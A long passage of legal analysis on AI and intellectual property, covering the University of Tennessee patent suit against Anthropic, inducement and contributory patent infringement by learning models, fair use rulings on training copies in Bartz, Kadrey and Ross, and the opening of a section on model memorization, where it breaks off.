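On 20 July 2026, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued the AI developer Anthropic in federal court in Delaware. Brittain reported for Reuters that it was thought to be the first patent suit against the company. GreyB's *University of Tennessee Research Foundation v. Anthropic PBC* lists the case as number 1:26-cv-00887 and identifies two patents, 10,019,470 and 10,095,718. Both come from work on neuromorphic computing, which builds networks of circuits modelled on nerve cells. The suit mainly targets Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software.

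The suit is about architecture, not anything Claude learned to do. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* describes it as a shift from training data to model design. Much of the public detail about the complaint comes from Hetzscholdt's *AI's intellectual-property reckoning will not end with training data*, a post whose analysis ChatGPT-5.6 wrote, so it is weaker evidence than the complaint itself. According to the post, the foundation compares parts of Claude Code to parts of a neuromorphic network. It claims that a scheduler that runs background tasks is a "central pattern generator", that the terminal display's layout grid is an array of neurons, and that an overflowing context window is a predicted component failure. Under the second patent, it claims that the model's weights are interconnected circuit elements.

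Training set those weights, but the accusation would be the same whatever their values. If Anthropic had trained Claude on entirely different text, the scheduler and the array of weights would still be there. In the route-planner case, by contrast, different training might have led to a different method that didn't infringe.

The suit still raises the question of who performs what, because Claude Code runs partly on the user's computer, where it displays text and executes commands, and partly on servers that run the model. The foundation reportedly accuses Anthropic both of infringing directly and of inducing its users to infringe. Whether a display grid on one machine and a language model on another form a single patented network depends on what the patent claims mean. Anthropic has reportedly rejected the allegations. The prior-use defence in section 273 is not available to it, because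 the patents date back to 2013, long before Claude Code, and because the section excludes inventions that belonged to universities or their licensing organisations when they were made.

A second set of cases comes closer to involving learned behaviour. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported that in November 2026 a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against one another. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), another post with an AI-written analysis, identifies the company as Flinn and adds that it filed a parallel suit against OpenAI. Most of the accusations concern structure and built-in functions, such as memory and document search, but one concerns models that evaluate possible answers and adjust their processing as they reason. Developers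 encourage this behaviour through training, so a court may have to decide whether Flinn's claims cover how the models are built or how they learned to behave.

### How far existing law can absorb the problem

Burk thinks that patent law can handle all of this without difficulty, as it did with living cells whose products nobody could predict. His view holds up well for the first three set-ups, because there is always a business or person whose machine carried out the steps, and the ordinary rules identify it. Direct infringement has always been harsh on the innocent, and the results here may seem harsh too, particularly for a user who downloaded a model and had no means of knowing what was in it. Burk notes that some commentators would soften the rule by reading a knowledge requirement into the statute.

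The fourth set-up is harder for Burk's theory to explain. Burk argues from causation that somebody is responsible because somebody switched the system on. But a method claim is infringed only if one party performed every step or is legally responsible for whoever did. When a user and a service each perform half the steps, there may be no infringer even though people caused every step. The same is true when one server is abroad, for example in Ireland. This gap is older than AI, as *Akamai* and *NTP* show, and Burk calls causation an existing weakness in patent doctrine that AI makes more visible. But developers can easily widen the gap by moving a step to the user's device or a foreign data centre.

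Burk also expects accidental infringement to cause little trouble, because patent owners will probably neither notice nor care until it becomes commercial or widespread. That is reasonable for a patented lens or filter, because a competitor can buy the product and take it apart. But a method that a model learned and carries out on a private server may be both commercial and widespread for years while the patent owner sees only the routes.

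## When supplying a model counts as inducing patent infringement

When customers run a route planner on their own machines, they, not the developer that sold it, perform any patented method it uses. The patent owner can sue the customers, but there may be thousands of them, and each claim may be worth little. The owner would usually rather sue the developer under 35 U.S.C. § 271(b), which treats anyone who actively induces infringement as an infringer too.

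Damages for inducement can be much larger than damages for direct infringement. *Commil v. Cisco* concerned a patented method of running Wi-Fi networks with several base stations. One jury awarded $3.7 million for direct infringement by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. A second jury awarded $63.7 million because Cisco had induced its customers to infringe, but the Federal Circuit then ordered a new trial on inducement.

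The patent owner must prove that somebody else directly infringed, that the supplier knew the acts were infringing, and that the supplier actively encouraged them. Suppose a company sells a route planner in January, and the planner keeps learning from the buyer's deliveries. In June it starts using a method that someone else patented in 2019. The patent owner will have trouble proving each of the three elements, especially that the supplier knew of the infringement.

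### Somebody must have infringed

The Supreme Court held in *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014), an earlier stage of the web-content dispute, that inducement requires a direct infringer. A jury had awarded more than $40 million, but the trial judge threw out the verdict because Limelight's customers did their own tagging. In 2012 the full Federal Circuit revived the case, reasoning that encouraging customers to perform the remaining steps could be inducement even if nobody was liable as a direct infringer.

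The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Alito imagined a defendant who pays someone to perform one step of a 12-step process when nobody performs the other eleven. If inducement did not depend on direct infringement, courts would have no principled reason to excuse that defendant from liability. Alito acknowledged that companies might avoid liability by dividing the steps with their customers, but he attributed the problem to the Federal Circuit's narrow view of direct infringement. The Federal Circuit broadened that view a year later.

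Company A therefore cannot be liable for inducing infringement of a method claim if the planner has learned the patented method but no customer ever triggers it. The patent owner must show that at least one customer's planner ran every step of the method in the United States. Congress has made it an infringement to export the components of a patented invention for assembly abroad, but the Federal Circuit held in *Cardiac Pacemakers v. St. Jude Medical* (2009) that this rule does not cover methods. If a German haulier buys the planner and runs it in Germany, company A has not induced infringement of a US method patent.

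### Why a developer is safe before anyone tells it

Section 271(b) does not mention knowledge. In *Global-Tech*, the U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the resulting ambiguity with the statement that a used-car salesman induced a customer to buy a damaged car, which leaves open whether the salesman knew about the damage. The Court relied on a 1964 decision that required knowledge of the patent for contributory infringement. It required the same knowledge for inducement because both kinds of liability grew out of the same older doctrine.

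In *Commil*, the Court held that a defendant must know both of the patent and that the acts infringe it, rejecting the argument by the patent owner and the US government that knowing of the patent was enough. A defendant that reasonably reads the claims differently from the patent owner is therefore not liable. Believing that the patent is invalid, however, is not a defence. The law presumes that patents are valid and requires clear and convincing evidence to overturn one, and a defence of reasonable belief would have let defendants avoid that burden. A defendant can still avoid liability by proving that the patent is invalid.

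In January company A could not have known of any infringement, because no planner was using the method yet. The infringement began in June, on a machine that A does not run and through steps that nobody at A wrote. Even an engineer at A who had read the patent would not know of the infringement unless she also knew what the planner had started to do. The inducement claim therefore normally fails for the whole period before somebody tells A about the infringement.

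A patent owner would have a weak argument that A "knew" of this patent because A trained its planner on a database that included it. *Global-Tech* depended on what the defendant believed, and nobody at the company forms a belief about a document just because it is one of millions in a training set.

### Avoiding patent searches

A company cannot avoid liability for inducement by deliberately staying ignorant. Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, the defendant, chose to copy a fryer sold overseas, and its president knew that products sold there usually carry no US patent markings. It then hired an attorney to study whether it could sell its fryer, but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court could see no motive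 for withholding this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

The Court also rejected the Federal Circuit's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. Neither recklessness nor negligence is enough.

Some technology companies tell their engineers not to read patents. A written policy to that effect is good evidence of deliberate avoidance, but it does not show what the company believed about any particular patent. A company that ships hundreds of features a year may rightly think it very likely that one of them matches a live patent. Pentalpha's belief was more specific, since it concerned one fryer copied from one maker. If a general suspicion were enough, most large software companies would be willfully blind to most software patents.

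Trial courts have not always been so strict. In *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019), a federal judge in Texas let a claim against the phone maker HTC proceed based on an allegation that the company had a policy of not reviewing other people's patents. The ruling concerned only whether the complaint was sufficient, but it still gives a developer reason to avoid a blanket ban on reviewing patents.

The risk of liability is greater once a developer has a specific hint that its model infringes. Suppose an engineer reports that the planner's routes match those of a rival that advertises a patented method, and a manager forbids her to look up the patent or test the planner. Or suppose the company asks a lawyer for an opinion but withholds its own test results. Both closely resemble what Pentalpha did.

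Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, would not have accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. He pointed out that a person can think infringement highly probable and still conclude, on balance, that there is none. That describes a developer with an opaque model rather well, but courts must follow the majority's rule.

### *Hikma* and the need for active steps

The Supreme Court gave its fullest account of active steps in *Hikma v. Amarin*, decided on 4 June 2026. Amarin sells the drug icosapent ethyl as Vascepa. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026), regulators approved it in 2012 for severe hypertriglyceridemia, a very high level of certain fats in the blood. In 2019 they approved a more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in patients who already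 take statins. Hikma, a generic manufacturer, had Amarin's patents on the older use invalidated, but Amarin had obtained new patents on the cardiovascular use.

Federal law lets a generic manufacturer leave a patented use off its label, which the industry calls a skinny label. Hikma did so. Doctors and pharmacists often treat a generic as interchangeable with the brand, however, so Amarin expected heart patients to receive Hikma's version anyway. It sued for inducement. Nothing that Hikma had published told anybody to use the drug for the heart, so Amarin relied on an accumulation of smaller things, which Cooley sets out:

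- Hikma's label omitted an old statement that the drug's effect on cardiovascular illness and death was undetermined, and it kept a description of a study in which some patients took statins.
- Its patient leaflet warned people with heart disease about side effects and added that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for unlisted purposes.
- Its website gave the drug's category as "hypertriglyceridemia", which is broader than the approved use.
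- Its press releases called the product "generic Vascepa" and quoted Vascepa's sales for both uses together.

The trial judge dismissed the complaint, but the Federal Circuit reinstated it because a physician could plausibly read all this as encouragement to prescribe the drug for any approved use.

A unanimous Supreme Court rejected that test. Platt's *The Critical Footnote in the Supreme Court's Hikma Pharmaceuticals Decision* reproduces the passage in which Justice Jackson explicitly rejected the Federal Circuit's recent approach. Inducement depends on whether the defendant actively encouraged infringement, "not merely how others may understand" its statements. Jackson distinguished statements designed to stimulate infringement from the larger class of statements that could stimulate it.

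Amarin's evidence did not show inducement. The law required Hikma to copy Amarin's label except for the patented use, and calling its drug "generic Vascepa" was truthful and normal in the industry. Omitting disclaimers was not an active step. The remaining statements were too vague to count as inducement. Jackson compared the drug category on Hikma's website to calling a leukemia treatment a "cancer drug".

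The Supreme Court did, however, reject Hikma's argument that encouragement must always be express. Implicit encouragement can be enough, but Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) reports that it must be "clear" to the relevant audience and "affirmative". Later courts will have to decide how clear it must be. A patent owner may still argue that several statements together amount to encouragement, provided that the argument does not depend on a guess about how readers will react.

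Lawyers disagree about how widely the decision applies. Haynes Boone's *Good News for Generics* leaves open whether courts will apply it outside the drug industry, while the Congressional Research Service expects it to make inducement harder to plead for other technologies too. The second view is more convincing because the Court took its rules on affirmative steps and ordinary distribution largely from *Global-Tech* and from *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, and those rules are not specific to medicine. An AI developer could not use Hikma's best defense, however, because no statute dictates what the developer writes in its documentation.

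Company A advertises that the planner "finds the fastest route". Customers could get that result by many methods, so the advertising is not an invitation to use the patented one, just as Hikma's website was not an invitation to treat heart disease.

### After a notice letter

In September the patent owner writes to company A, encloses the patent and compares each claimed step with what the planner appears to do. A now knows of the patent. Whether it knows that its customers infringe is less certain, because it may have a reasonable reading of the claims under which they don't, and it may be unable to tell from the weights which steps the planner performs. A can test the planner, though, and if the tests show it performing every step, A will know what it does. If A refuses to run them, the patent owner will compare it to Pentalpha. A will answer that failing to look is not the deliberate avoidance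 the Court required, but a more detailed letter makes that answer weaker.

A developer that keeps selling a planner unchanged, with a neutral description, is probably not inducing infringement, even when it knows that some buyers will infringe. Fed Circuit Blog (2026) quotes Jackson's statement that "mere knowledge of infringing potential or of actual infringing uses" does not make a distributor liable. Ordinary acts of distribution also don't count as the active steps that inducement requires.

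Pentalpha's case was different because its customers bought the fryers to resell them, and the resale infringed the patent. A buyer of the planner doesn't need to perform the patented method if the planner can find routes in other ways. A developer whose product can only perform the patented method is more exposed to an inducement claim, though contributory infringement is the more natural claim against it.

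A supplier takes a greater risk when its documentation tells customers which function to use. The treatise chapter *Inducing Infringement Under §271(b)* describes *Toshiba v. Imation*, a case about recordable DVDs. Users infringed if they chose to "finalize" a disc, which wrote a test pattern onto it, and Imation's manuals recommended finalizing. The trial judge ruled for Imation because users could choose not to finalize. The Federal Circuit vacated that ruling, since a substantial lawful use does not rule out inducement.

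If A's guide recommends switching on an "adaptive" mode, and A has learned that the mode carries out the patented method, A is in much the same position as Imation. The guide need not list the steps, because customers perform them by following the recommendation, whether or not they have heard of the patent. A guide that only tells customers to enter a destination is harder to classify. If the planner performs the method on every trip, following even that instruction always leads to infringement, but any supplier would have to say at least that much about how to use its product.

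With a language model, the instruction to infringe may come from the model's output. Suppose a user asks how to cure rubber faster, and the model replies with a patented heating schedule. The instruction is clear, and the user's factory infringes by following it, but the developer neither wrote nor approved it. *Hikma* requires encouragement designed to bring about infringement, and offering a general question-answering service does not usually qualify. The developer would face a greater risk of liability if, after notice, it put the schedule into the model's standing instructions or rewarded the model for recommending it, because those would be the developer's own affirmative acts.

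**Failure to retrain.** A does not induce infringement simply by declining to retrain the planners already sold, because that is an omission. Cooley reports that the Court refused to impose liability for "mere omissions, inactions, or nonfeasance" because ordinary merchants could otherwise be liable for any misuse of their goods.

The patent owner can reasonably reply that once A has a copy of the patent, it can describe the patented features and penalize them in training, much as Koza's group steered its software away from Campbell's filter. Refusing an easy fix may suggest that A wants the infringement to continue. In *Grokster*, the Court treated a failure to develop filters as supporting evidence of intent, but added in a footnote that it would not be enough alone. A court could treat a refusal to retrain the same way, alongside a guide that recommends the infringing mode.

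None of this helps a developer that hosts the planner itself, since a direct infringer is liable with or without a letter.

### Kline's product manual

In Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026), Gregory Kline, an intellectual property lawyer at the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, gives an example in which the possible inducer supplies a product rather than a model. A research team is preparing a user manual, and an employee uses a language model to get a method for customers to follow. The team considers the method routine, so the patent lawyers never see it, and the product ships with the manual. Six months later, a patent owner sends a notice letter.

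Kline thinks such methods go unnoticed because a model's answer reads like advice from a knowledgeable colleague. It lacks the authors and citations of a journal article and the owner and numbered claims of a patent, any of which might prompt a researcher to ask a lawyer. The absence of these warning signs also makes willful blindness hard to prove for the first six months.

If the company used the method itself, it directly infringed from the first day. Each customer in the United States who follows every step also infringes. According to Kline, the company becomes liable for inducing those customers only after notice, and the claim rests on either its continued distribution of the manual or its "failure to issue prompt corrective communication".

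Continued distribution is a sound basis for an inducement claim. Giving customers a manual that sets out a patented method step by step, with instructions to follow it, is clear and affirmative encouragement to infringe, and the company can hardly deny knowing of the patent after receiving the letter. A reasonable belief that the method falls outside the claims would still be a defence.

Failure to correct is another matter. Kline wrote two weeks after *Hikma* but does not discuss it, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the Court's rule on omissions. Suppose the company shipped 500 manuals before the letter and 200 after it, then stopped. The claims sort out as follows:

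| Customers' use of the method | Is the company liable for inducing it? |
|---|---|
| Before the letter, from the first 500 manuals | No, because it did not know |
| After the letter, from the later 200 manuals | Probably, because it distributed the instructions with knowledge |
| After the letter, from the first 500 manuals | Disputed: it acted before it knew, and afterwards only stayed silent |

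The patent owner has a real argument that Kline's company must correct its old manuals. Hikma had never told anyone to use its drug for the heart, so it had no infringing instruction to correct. Kline's company did tell its customers to perform the method, and they are still following that instruction. Tort law sometimes requires a person who innocently made a false statement to correct it after learning the truth, and the patent owner would argue for a similar duty here.

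The company has the stronger argument, because section 271(b) requires active inducement and, under *Hikma*, inaction does not qualify. But relying on that argument would be unwise. Leaving the manual on its website is continued distribution, and so is a support engineer's advice to "follow the protocol in chapter 4". A short correction costs far less than a trial over whether the company kept distributing the manual or merely failed to act.

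The developer of the language model is a further step removed. It did not know about the patent or the manual, and it did not encourage anyone to perform the method.

### Contributory infringement

Unlike inducement, contributory infringement under 35 U.S.C. § 271(c) does not require the seller to encourage infringement. The section covers things especially made or adapted for infringing use, including apparatus for carrying out a patented process, but exempts staple articles or commodities suitable for substantial non-infringing use. *Commil* confirms that, as with inducement, the seller must know of both the patent and the infringement.

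The exemption for products with substantial non-infringing uses normally protects the developer of a general-purpose language model, even if the model can carry out a patented compression method. The Federal Circuit said in *Vita-Mix v. Basic Holding* (2009) that a non-infringing use is substantial unless it is unusual, far-fetched, impractical, experimental or the like. Writing letters, translating contracts and correcting code easily meet that standard.

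The patent owner's best answer comes from *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009). Microsoft's Outlook had many lawful uses, but the Federal Circuit focused on its calendar tool for picking dates and upheld a finding of contributory infringement because using that tool infringed. A patent owner would want a court to isolate the model's compression ability in the same way. The comparison is strained because Microsoft's programmers wrote the date-picker as a separate tool, whereas a learned ability is spread over weights that also serve other tasks, and often nobody can remove it cleanly. The comparison is more persuasive if the developer packages the ability as a named function or supplies it as a separate add-on file of weights.

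A narrowly trained model may have no substantial non-infringing use to protect its developer. Suppose a developer sells a small model that only compresses one factory's sensor readings, and always by the three patented steps. Before notice, the developer is not liable for contributory infringement because it does not know of the patent or the infringement. After notice, each further sale may be contributory infringement, even if the developer never encourages anyone to infringe. If the model used a different method for a third of its files, the developer could argue that this was a substantial non-infringing use.

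Timing also matters because section 271(c) applies to what the seller sold. Company A's planner did not use the patented method in January and was not especially adapted for it, so the January sale was not contributory infringement, regardless of what the planner learned in June. If A copies the June weights into the units it sells in October, after the letter, it can no longer make the same argument about those units.

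Developers that give their weights away can also argue that section 271(c) does not cover them, because it applies only to sales, offers to sell and imports. Section 271(b) has no such limit, so offering a free download with instructions for the patented method can still amount to inducement.

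## Whether copying works to train a model is lawful

A developer has to copy works to train a model on them, so it can infringe copyright before the model produces any output. How a model was trained can therefore decide a copyright case, although how it learned a method makes no difference to direct patent infringement.

### The copies made for training

Training a language model on a novel involves making several copies of the book. The developer first buys, scans or downloads a digital file. It then makes a cleaned copy, without page numbers or duplicate passages, and another copy in tokens, the short strings of characters that a model processes as numbers. During training, the developer's computers load the tokens and adjust the model's weights. The copies made before the weights are adjusted are ordinary copies, which an engineer could turn back into a readable novel. Whether the weights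 are a further copy is a separate dispute.

The developer makes these training copies itself, and it makes them deliberately. Even if nobody at the company wanted the model to memorize any of the book, people chose to obtain it and wrote the program that duplicated it. A deployer that only uses the finished model has not made any of these copies, but one that trains a downloaded model further on a collection of articles has copied those articles. Preventing the model from quoting the book later does not undo the copying, though it may help to excuse it.

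The usual excuse in the United States is fair use, which the defendant has to prove. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, and courts weigh them together without a formula:

- **Purpose.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and how far it is "transformative", meaning that it has a different purpose or character from the original.
- **Nature of the work.** Novels get stronger protection than factual works.
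- **Amount.** Courts ask how much the defendant took, and whether its purpose justified taking that much.
- **Market effect.** The question is what the use does to the market for the work, including what would happen if everyone did the same.

### *Bartz*: lawful training, unlawful library

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that replacing purchased print books with digital copies was also fair use. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library (Sookman 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright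 fair use*).

The authors did not allege that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup therefore readily found no market harm from substitution, since nobody would use Claude in place of a book it did not reproduce. The authors also argued that they had lost fees for training licences. The judge answered that such a market is "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. If it were, an owner could defeat any fair use defence by offering to sell a licence for the use in question.

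Anthropic argued that the same reasoning covered its library, citing earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying as a step towards something new. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Alsup distinguished the Google Books litigation because the libraries there had started with authorized copies. In the video game cases, the defendants had bought the cartridges they copied, whereas Anthropic had bought nothing at that stage and kept books it had decided never to train on.

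Judge Alsup thought that a developer would also infringe if it downloaded a pirated book, trained on it at once and then deleted it. However, he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, in a passage included in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). His view is therefore a warning to developers rather than a holding.

The claim over the library was heading for trial as a class action when Anthropic settled in September 2025. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling that the training was fair use.

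### *Kadrey*: a win for Meta on a thin record

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloads by their purpose, so their pirate source did not rule out fair use. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them.

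Most of Chhabria's opinion concerned market effect, which the plaintiffs had argued badly. They said that Llama would reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract text had produced no more than about 50 words of any of them. Their argument about lost licence fees failed for the same reason as in *Bartz*. Chhabria thought they could have won by arguing market dilution, the harm that a flood of competing works does to a book even when none of them copies it. But they had barely raised this argument and had offered no meaningful evidence for it.

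In a hypothetical case, a romance novel that would have sold 10,000 copies sells 8,000 because readers have turned to AI-written romances that share no sentence with it. On the traditional view, the 2,000 lost sales do not count, since copyright has never protected authors from rivals who write their own books. Chhabria would count them because the developer copied books to build the model that produces the competing books. He expected the effect to vary by type of work and to be greater for ordinary genre fiction than for books by well-known writers.

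A plaintiff would still have to separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from the effect of having capable models at all, since a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text might also write romances. One novel among millions also adds almost nothing to a model, though this is less of a problem than it looks because the statute's market test includes the effect of widespread copying of the same kind. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, makes the more basic objection that individual copyrights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harms. If cheap writing hurts authors as a group, Congress may have reason to act, but that harm is an awkward basis for one author's claim.

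### *Ross*: a function learned from headnotes

The third case comes closest to learned behaviour, because the system used what it learned from the protected text to do something else and never displayed the text to anyone. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision, issued on 29 September 2026, as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

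Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, sets out how the engine learned to choose the passages:

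1. ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor.
2. Each memo asked a legal question, and the writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. An invented headnote such as "A landlord who accepts late rent may waive eviction" would become "Does a landlord who accepts late rent waive eviction?"
3. Under the question came four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
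4. ROSS converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its system to recognize which passages answer which questions.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the headnotes, memo questions and opinions himself. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him as saying that, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes and so well placed to decide whether the texts were similar. He found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair use.

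*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the appeal court's reasoning on each fair use factor. ROSS argued that its purpose was different because its users saw only public judicial opinions and the headnotes were an intermediate step. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but it found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same. The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured ROSS because they were published and largely factual.

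On the amount copied, ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,000, so the figure must cover far more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed, because it could have written its questions from the opinions. Bibas had decided this factor for ROSS because the product never showed a headnote to the public. The market effect factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

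| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Nature of the work | Favours owner | Favours owner | Slightly favours developer |
| Amount | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Market effect | Favours developer | Favours developer, for lack of evidence | Favours owner |

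Copyright does not cover functions, and the court did not hold that Thomson Reuters owns the skill of matching questions to passages. ROSS could lawfully have taught its system the same skill if LegalEase had written its 25,000 questions from the opinions. But learning an unprotected function did not excuse copying protected text to do it. In the software cases ROSS relied on, defendants had to copy code to reach the functional parts underneath. ROSS copied headnotes because it was quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

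Whether ROSS's use looks transformative depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the purpose. Both products help people find law, but a ranking system doesn't summarize a judgment for a reader as a headnote does, so ROSS looks much more transformative under that narrower description. The court chose the broader one partly because ROSS had presented its product as a replacement. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision on fair use and on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The merger objection is somewhat persuasive for a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, though Bibas had selected headnotes that differed markedly from the opinions they summarized.

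ROSS did not dispute on appeal that the use of the headnotes by LegalEase and its subcontractor was attributable to it, so the court made no rule about who is liable for a contractor's copying. A developer that buys training data should still not expect the purchase to protect it, because it makes its own copies when it trains a model.

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI" because it created no new expression, and she called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow approach. It conceded in its brief that copying by an AI company may be fair in other circumstances, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The Copyright Alliance, a group for copyright owners, nonetheless published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*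 (2026). The worry is justified for a developer that trains a model on one publisher's work in order to replace that publisher. The fair use analysis is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to compare with a novel's.

The appeal covered only two certified questions, so the rest of the case remains with the Delaware court. ROSS, which stopped operating in 2021, ordinarily has until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

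### Is training like reading?

Judge Alsup made the best case that copying works to train a model is lawful. People read books, remember them and draw on them for the rest of their lives, without owing the author a fee each time. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes his comparison of Claude to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". He answered the complaint that Claude would produce competing books by saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well does so too. Most of what a model takes from a book is grammar, facts, style and ways of building a plot, which everyone is free to use.

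In *Kadrey*, Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a child who learns from a novel may write a few books in a lifetime, whereas one person with a model can produce any number with very little time or effort. An older objection to the comparison is that reading makes no copy. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a company scientist had photocopied eight journal articles for his research files, wanting only to learn from them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, still held that the copying was not fair use, partly because publishers already had a system for licensing photocopies.

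Developers can distinguish *Texaco*, because the photocopies served the same purpose as another subscription, while nobody reads a training copy. The same court later allowed whole-book scanning in the HathiTrust and Google Books cases, where the copies were used to build a search index. Comparing training to reading best supports a point that few dispute, that a model may use the ideas in a book. It does much less to justify the copies, because their lawfulness depends on what the developer made them for and how they affect the author's market.

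### The OpenAI cases

The next large test is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in combined suits by the New York Times, authors and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. The defendants say their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, and the publishers say the companies copied without a licence to make competing products. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers assert 10.8 million works in the litigation.

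Stein is bound by *Texaco*, *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*. He can also adopt the reasoning of *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which do not bind him. He will have to address the two questions that divided the California judges: whether dilution counts, and whether a pirated source matters separately from the training. Sag, who formally supports neither side, would consider the source only as part of market effect, which would remove the distinction between source and training that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

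The answer matters to many other defendants. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counts over 100 lawsuits filed against AI companies as of June 2026, most of them copyright claims. That total includes some suits that have ended, so the number of US copyright cases still pending is lower.

### Europe's fixed exceptions

European developers cannot plead fair use, but a 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. Research organizations may copy for scientific research even if the owner objects. Lawyers still argue over whether mining includes training a generative model. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies novels in London to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. British law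 does not apply to copying done in another country.

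## How much copyrighted text models memorize, and how it is measured

Anthropic and Meta won their 2025 fair use rulings partly because nobody had shown that their models output the plaintiffs' books. Yet researchers have recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from one Llama model and from one version of Claude, but very little of many other books.

### Why training produces memorization

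A language model is trained to predict the next token, and it can do this well on a passage by memorizing it. Its weights cannot hold all of its training text, so it usually improves more efficiently by learning grammar, facts and common phrasing. But it retains some passages much more fully than others.

The best-understood cause of memorization is repetition. If the training data contains the opening of a famous novel 1,000 times, in pirated copies, reviews and collections of quotations, training adjusts the weights 1,000 times to make those words more likely. Larger models also memorize more because they have more weights in which to store detail. Beyond these two factors, Lemley and Cooper (2026) acknowledge in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that nobody can say precisely when and why memorization occurs.

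Models can also memorize rare text. If a phrase appears once and resembles nothing else in the training data, no general pattern will predict it, so the model can get it right only by memorizing it. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical work showing that some memorization may be necessary for learning. They have no incentive to exaggerate this, because they argue that memorization matters much less to copyright than many people think.

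*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) credits the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with first showing, in 2021, that a language model could reproduce its training data word for word. Carlini's group later found that larger models memorize more, and that text duplicated in the training data is memorized more. Early studies mostly reported averages over a whole training set, which are of little use to a novelist suing over one book, so more recent experiments measure memorization of individual books.

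### The probability of reproducing a passage

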